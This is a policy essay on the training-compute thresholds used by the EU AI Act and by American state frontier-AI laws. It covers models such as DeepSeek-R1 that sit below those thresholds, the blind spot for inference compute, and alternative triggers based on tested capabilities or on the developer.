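xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Only a handful of models had passed that threshold by mid-2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Both sources cite Epoch AI's projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

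More models are above the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, though the exact number is hard to establish. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. A cluster of 100,000 chips can do that much computation in three days, so the largest models of any company with such a cluster are almost certainly above the threshold.

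The best-documented model below both thresholds is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Training it took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold and less than 4 percent of the American one. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that it matched the reported performance of o1, which OpenAI had released months earlier. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the example shows that a model can be close to the frontier when it is released and still be well below the thresholds.

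These figures do not measure the share of use that the thresholds cover. Suppose a company's chatbot runs on two models, a flagship trained with more than 10^26 operations and a distilled model trained with less, and sends three quarters of messages to the distilled model. The law's reach could fairly be described as all of the company's users, since a covered developer serves them, as half of its models, or as the quarter of messages that a covered model answers.

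To calculate the share of messages answered by models above a threshold, an outsider would need each model's training compute and the number of messages it answers. The American laws do not make companies publish either figure. The report California requires on a new model covers its release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, among other things. New York's disclosure statement identifies the company, its owners and people to contact. In the EU, a developer above the threshold must give the Commission its compute estimate to two significant figures, so the regulator can know a model's training compute, but it would still need data from the company's servers to count the messages.

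A reasonable guess is that the thresholds cover most users but a smaller share of messages. The companies that can afford the largest training runs tend to own the best-known chatbots and have the strongest reasons to answer ordinary questions with smaller models. The actual shares could be different, and they could shift whenever a company changes which model handles which questions.

### Extreme risks and everyday use

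Supporters of these laws usually answer the criticism that they miss everyday use by saying they were never meant to cover it. California's legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections by excluding models below the compute threshold, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and dropping a requirement for independent audits.

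The omission was therefore deliberate, and it leaves many everyday harms to other laws. Maldonado points out that rules on discrimination, surveillance and the misuse of data depend on how people use a system. An employer who screens job applicants with a small model must obey the same discrimination law as one who uses a large model, and the AI Act's rules on biometric identification do not depend on training compute. The point about everyday use is therefore a weak objection to the American laws.

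This objection has more force against the EU. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's "reach" and by its effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole, which goes well beyond mass casualties. A model that took 5 × 10^24 operations to train and answers questions for half of Europe could fit that description. Annex XIII, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the Commission may consider when deciding whether to put a smaller model in the strict class. One factor is the number of registered end-users. Another is market impact, which is presumed to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Everyday use can therefore trigger the duties, but only if the Commission decides to act.

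The American laws do less well when judged by their own aim. The risk of catastrophe depends on whether a model can give serious help to someone building a weapon or attacking a power grid, and a model with few users can do that. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn in *Position* that long inference shrinks the gap between the best proprietary models and models that anyone can download. A company can block dangerous requests on its own servers but has much less control over a downloaded copy. The paper reports that a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with four billion parameters, performed about as well as a larger OpenAI reasoning model when it used a new method for combining many attempts.

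The SciCode result suggests that larger models still have an advantage on the hardest problems, and a disaster would probably require solving hard problems. The thresholds are therefore likely to cover the most dangerous models at any given time, but they may miss models that reach the same level a year or two later with much less compute. A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. If the projection of 200 models by 2030 is right, many of the models above 10^26 will be ordinary products far behind the best, and their developers will still have to write catastrophic-risk reports.

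### Proposals for a better trigger

Governments have mostly discussed how high the threshold should be. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, and the version of the Act in force that July still set the threshold at 10^25. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

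A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, proposes much lower thresholds. Its proposed international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. The ban would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, but the agreement would also restrict many ordinary models, since the EU's guidelines treat 10^23 as typical for a language model with only a billion parameters.

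Raising or lowering a training-compute threshold would still leave out the compute a model uses at inference. Legislators could count inference too, so that a model trained with 10^24 operations but allowed 14 times the usual number of tokens would count as a 10^25 model. They would then have to decide how much more inference is equivalent to ten times more training compute, and estimates range from 10 to 100 times. The same model could also cross the threshold whenever a customer changed a setting.

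Caparelli Piochi proposes a more practical version for the EU. Developers would declare the longest reasoning they allow for each request and test for dangerous capabilities at that limit rather than at a lower default. The rule would work for models that run on the developer's servers, but anyone who downloads a model can set their own limit. For open models, Caparelli Piochi therefore asks only for disclosure in the documentation.

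Testing capabilities directly would come closest to the laws' purpose. Maldonado wants the US Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The EU already defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition keeps the strict class from covering too many models, because models leave it as more advanced ones appear. It doesn't address absolute danger, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after better models appear.

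Capability tests also come late. A developer could forecast the results before training, as the EU allows when developers contest the presumption, but it has an incentive to forecast low. The tests can miss abilities that appear only when users give the model more time or better tools. Compute could remain the first filter for choosing which models regulators must test, as Heim and Koessler suggested, but that filter would still miss models distilled from larger ones and small models that work for a long time.

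The third option is to base the trigger on the developer. The American laws do this in part, because the full set of duties applies only to companies that cross the compute line and earn more than $500 million. New York's 2025 bill used spending on training instead of revenue. The table compares four invented companies.

| Developer | EU | California and New York today | New York's 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
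| Revenue of $20 billion, trains with 3 × 10^26 | Strict duties | All duties | Covered |
| Revenue of $50 million, spends $400 million training with 2 × 10^26 | Strict duties | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Revenue of $5 billion, trains with 5 × 10^25 | Strict duties, unless rebutted | None | Not covered |
| Small firm, distils another company's model for $4 million | Lighter duties, if general-purpose | None | Not covered |

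The second company shows the weakness of a revenue test. A well-funded laboratory without a product can train one of the world's largest models and earn almost nothing, so it would not have to publish or follow a safety framework. A spending test would cover it. The revenue test exempts start-ups that could not easily pay for compliance, but a company that can spend $400 million on one training run could.

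Epoch AI and Goemans and colleagues both suggest going further by regulating some matters at the level of the organisation. Once a company had trained one very large model, its duties could cover everything it built, including the distilled models that most of its customers use. Nobody would have to decide whose operations counted towards the compute threshold. The drawback would be paperwork for harmless products, which regulators would probably need to exempt.

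A trigger based on the developer would still miss the fourth company and anyone who downloads an open model and runs it for millions of tokens at a time. That takes many chips, which most people would have to rent. Goemans and colleagues therefore include cloud providers in their proposals, since those providers may be the only ones who can see that a customer is using a small model this way.
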